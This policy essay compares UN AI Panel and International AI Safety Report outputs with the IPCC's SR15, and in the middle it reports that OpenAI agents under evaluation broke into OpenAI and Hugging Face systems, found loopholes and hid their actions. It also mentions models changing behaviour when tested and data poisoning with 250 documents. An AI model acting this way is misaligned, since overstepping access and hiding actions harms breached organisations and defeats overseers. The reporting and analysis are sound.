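### Reports that governments do not approve

The UN AI Panel can move faster than the IPCC mainly because governments don't have to approve its reports. According to the FAQ, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. But governments may find it easier to disregard a text they had no part in.

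Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* how governments disagreed over their influence on the panel. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and more influence over who sat on it. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution they agreed on does not define the panel's working methods. Oweke says thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, though the resolution sets no standard of review for either. Less outside review would make the members' interests matter more, and by his count four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies.

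Research on the IPCC supports part of the case for involving governments. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) draws on interviews and round tables to advise the designers of a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance. It found that officials learn the subject and come to feel some ownership of the result just by reviewing a draft. But only about 40 of the IPCC's 195 member governments actively take part in approving its texts. Some participants, including De Pryck, thought that approving the outline and reviewing the draft might be enough to win governments' support, and the authors would then decide the final text.

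The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), one of the precedents the Advisory Body listed, works roughly this way. The General Assembly created it in 1955 to assess the levels and effects of radiation. Governments commission its reports through the Assembly and nominate its scientists, but they do not approve the text line by line. Even so, radiation safety standards around the world rely on its estimates. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because UNSCEAR has had seventy years to earn its reputation and its members are states that send scientific delegations, while members of the UN AI Panel serve in a personal capacity.

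Government approval may achieve less than its defenders hope. The United States and Saudi Arabia did not block SR15's summary in Incheon, but two months later they refused to welcome the report. Governments had earlier given the IPCC a question and a deadline, which did not require any control over the findings. A right to request thematic briefs, which the AI panel could decline, would give developing countries some of the influence they sought in the negotiations. Richer countries might still resist it, since they opposed much looser links.

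## How the AI Safety Report's Key Updates and the UN brief compare

By the end of September 2026, the International AI Safety Report had published two short Key Updates and the UN AI Panel had published one short thematic brief. The experts appear to have chosen the subject of each one themselves. Because the reports are recent, there is much less evidence about them than about SR15, but they show how an AI assessment turns out without most of the IPCC's procedure.

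### Two Key Updates in six weeks

The first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 15 October 2025. It has 32 pages, about a third of them references, whereas the full edition of January 2025 has nearly 300. It covers changes in AI capabilities since January and their implications for several risks. Bengio explains in the foreword that it concentrates on areas where the changes had been especially significant. Its section on risks covers only those with substantial new evidence.

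Some of their findings concerned developments since the full edition went to press. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards because, after their own tests, they could not rule out that it would help someone make a biological weapon. A few laboratory studies found that some models could recognise when they were being tested and change their behaviour.

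The update was soon out of date. It concluded that AI systems still had significant weaknesses in carrying out a whole cyberattack without human guidance. Within nine months, agents at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems with no human directing the individual steps, and the UN brief is about that incident.

The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed on 25 November, 41 days after the first. Its 28 pages cover technical safeguards and risk management. At least 12 companies had published or announced a policy for testing and controlling their most capable models, more than double the number at the start of the year. Attackers given ten attempts could still trick a model with specially written inputs about half the time. Researchers had also shown that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular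 prompts. The *Second Key Update* judged it too early to tell whether the new government frameworks would work, since most dated from 2025.

Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of both updates, with 16 other writers on the first and 11 on the second. They had 23 senior advisers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. An Expert Advisory Panel included representatives of the countries and organisations that back the report. This somewhat resembles the IPCC's government review, except that the panel's members gave "technical feedback only" and could not block a sentence. As chair, Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text. The UK government published both updates, owns the copyright and provides part of the secretariat. However, according to the disclaimers, the updates do not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported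 them, so a minister who dislikes a finding can attribute it to Bengio.

The Key Updates had looser rules on evidence than the IPCC. SR15 could cite a new paper only if a journal had accepted it by the cut-off date. The Key Updates cite journal articles too, but also preprints, surveys and system cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of a new model. If they had relied on journals alone, they could have said little about models released that summer. They put an asterisk beside every reference that an AI company published, and beside preprints where at least half the authors work for one. The asterisks show readers how much a finding depends on the industry, but not what a company has left out. The figures on attackers' success, for example, come from the developers themselves.

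No Key Update seems to have appeared since the Office of the Chair released the second full edition on 3 February 2026. Australia's industry department, which presents the updates to the public there, still counted two when it revised its page *Second key update* (2025) on 1 June 2026, and there was no public sign of a third by early December. The first fast report on the summer's incident came from the other body that Bengio helps to lead.

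### The UN panel's first brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July, before Hugging Face knew whose model was responsible. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved. It published its full account on 26 August, according to Washenko's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (2026).

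The UN AI Panel released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, 67 days after the first public disclosure, 62 days after OpenAI's admission and 26 days after OpenAI's full account. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that July, the panel had said it would use briefs to address developments as they arose, so the choice of subject fits that plan.

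The panel examined what the incident shows about one way people could lose control of AI, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with people's intentions. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot count on being able to steer, restrain or halt an autonomous AI system. It drew on the two companies' disclosures, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The panel found that greater capability can help such agents find loopholes and hide their actions, and that stopping this incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. It also observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

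This partly filled a gap in the first Key Update, which had warned that the evidence on deceptive behaviour came mainly from laboratories. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio stressed that this time it had happened "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were undergoing tests, but the systems they compromised were real. One incident can show that something is possible, but it is little evidence of how often to expect it.

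The panel made no recommendations, but it reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Any estimate would have been close to a guess, so leaving it out was reasonable. But as a result, the brief has nothing like SR15's paired figures for 1.5°C and 2°C, which officials could turn into targets.

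The people who presented the brief were less restrained. In the press release, panel member Qinghua Lu said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's news service reported the release under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Two days later, Bengio addressed the Security Council about the same events. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he argued that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, but a diplomat who heard the speech and saw the headline would reasonably have assumed that the panel had made recommendations.

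The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updated versions on the same page, with the earlier ones listed below. Anyone who cites the brief should give the date of the version. The panel does after publication some of the revision that the IPCC does beforehand with its second draft, but by then the first version has already had most of the press coverage.

### Interim editions and an incident report

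| | SR15 | Key Updates | UN brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | Governments, in the Paris decision | The chair and writers, as far as the texts show | The panel |
| Time taken | 34 months from invitation to approval | Not published; the two appeared 41 days apart | 67 days from first public disclosure of the incident |
| Length | 616 pages | 32 and 28 pages | Not given in the press release |
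| Authors | 74 lead authors, 17 review editors and 133 contributors | 2 lead writers, with 16 and 11 others | The 40-member panel; the press release names no lead authors |
| Evidence admitted | Published research, with new papers accepted by a cut-off date | Journal articles, preprints, surveys and company documents | Company disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research |
| Review | Two rounds by outsiders, with 42,001 comments across the drafts | Technical feedback from advisers, including an international panel | None described in the press release; open to revision |
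| Government approval | Summary approved line by line | None | None |
| Documented use | UK net-zero law, Glasgow Climate Pact | Summaries on an Australian government website | Article by Lebanon's human rights commission |

The Key Updates are better described as interim editions than as special reports. The full report covers capabilities, risks and ways of managing them. The first update covered capabilities and risks and the second covered risk management, so together they spanned the whole field. The second update left out society's resilience to harm, one of four layers of defence it described, because the February edition would cover it. The updates also followed the report's own calendar, coming out sixteen and ten weeks before that edition. In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio described them as a way to keep decision-makers informed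 until then.

The second Key Update has the better claim to be a special report, because it keeps to one topic, which is all the IPCC requires. But it has no equivalent of paragraph 21 of the Paris decision. The update describes how companies, researchers and governments approach risk management, and concludes that the overall effectiveness of their measures remains uncertain. That finding is useful, but nobody had said beforehand how they would use it. A regulator choosing between two safeguards would have needed the update to answer a narrower question.

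The brief is closer to SR15. It has one subject and a question that fits in a sentence, and the panel timed it for the week when world leaders gather at the General Assembly. However, an event prompted the brief, whereas governments prompted SR15, and this affected the available evidence as well as the timetable. Researchers had almost three years to produce the studies the IPCC needed, while the UN AI Panel had a single case and had to rely on the existing record. The brief resembles an accident investigation combined with a literature review, and it is closest to the ad hoc reports on emerging issues that the UN's High-Level Advisory Body proposed in 2024.

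### What the authors gave up for speed

The panel depended on OpenAI for much of its information about the incident. In late July, AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions, according to Fortune (2026). If OpenAI had taken until October, the panel would have had to publish without the company's full account or miss its target week. OpenAI also contributed to the 23-page report that Hugging Face published in July, so the two companies' accounts were not fully independent. Of the main accounts the panel names, only METR's came from outside the two companies.

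The brief would have been worse if it had come out sooner. In mid-July Hugging Face could not say which model the agents used, so a panel that published then would have been writing about an unknown attacker. The brief took ten weeks, which was short by the IPCC's standards but long enough for the basic facts to become known.

The loss of review is harder to measure. Hansson and colleagues could study how SR15's authors answered 717 comments on a single technology. The Key Updates list their advisers but not the advisers' objections or the writers' responses, and the panel's press release mentions no outside reviewers. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging whether the writers dealt with serious objections. There are also small signs of haste, such as the press release printing a sentence from Lu's statement twice.

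No delegation could bargain over the wording of these reports the way Saudi Arabia did in Incheon, and no government has endorsed their findings. It is too early to tell whether this has made the reports easier to ignore.

### Criticism of the subject and the framing

The main published criticism of the brief is by Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They first ask why the panel began with this incident, and why it treated it as a problem of AI agents when they see a familiar failure of secure design and company oversight. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. The company gave agents a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its norms weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. In their view, calling this misalignment shifts the blame from the company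 to the model.

The critics also object to the panel's language. The panel states that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply anything like a human mind. But the critics point out that it elsewhere describes agents that "willingly" took a risk for the benefit of the group. They would have preferred a report focused on legal liability, which gives governments grounds to act without settling any dispute about catastrophic risk.

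Parts of this criticism are overstated. The panel's press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident. The disclaimer about language, which Tucker and colleagues quote, attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. The brief does discuss liability, and the difficulty of proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. The complaint about language is stronger, at least where the panel infers motives from what agents wrote. The first Key Update cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

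The objection to the choice of case is the hardest for the panel to answer. When critics asked why the IPCC was studying 1.5°C, it could point to an invitation from governments. The UN AI Panel chose its own subject, so it has to defend the choice on its merits, and it has a co-chair who is well known for his concern about loss of control. Three months earlier, the same three critics and two colleagues had argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel had not explained how it secures its independence.

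The Key Updates seem to have drawn little direct criticism, but an objection to the January 2025 edition also applies to them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that the report relies mainly on technical ways of reducing risk, and that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. The second update has eight pages on technical methods and three on institutions, including the conclusion. This may be partly because a report on the latest findings will tend to be technical. Technical researchers post preprints within weeks, while evidence on whether a law or a company policy works takes years to gather.

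### Early signs of use

Governments have made some use of both products. Australia's industry department put a summary of the first Key Update on its website the day it came out, and named the Australian organisations that had contributed. In *First key update* (2025), the department also concluded that governing AI needs more work, which the update's writers had avoided saying. A report without recommendations ought to work this way, with governments deciding for themselves what follows from the evidence, though the department's conclusion falls well short of a decision.

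The brief reached a state body within two weeks. On 3 October, *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), from Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission, discussed the brief's implications for human control and human rights. Such a brief can help readers such as a small country's commission, which is unlikely to have the staff to work through the companies' reports itself.

The incident prompted other political reactions more than the brief did. By 18 August, a month before the panel published, members of the US Congress had already demanded urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Bengio raised the subject with governments at the Security Council two days after the release, but he was speaking about the events themselves, and it would be hard to separate the effect of his speech from that of the brief.

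By early December 2026, the brief had been out for eleven weeks. SR15 had led the UK government to ask for advice on a net-zero target within eleven weeks of its release, and countries had already argued in Katowice over how to receive it. These responses came quickly because ministers and negotiators had been waiting for the report. The UN AI Panel's work is meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which does not meet again until 2027.
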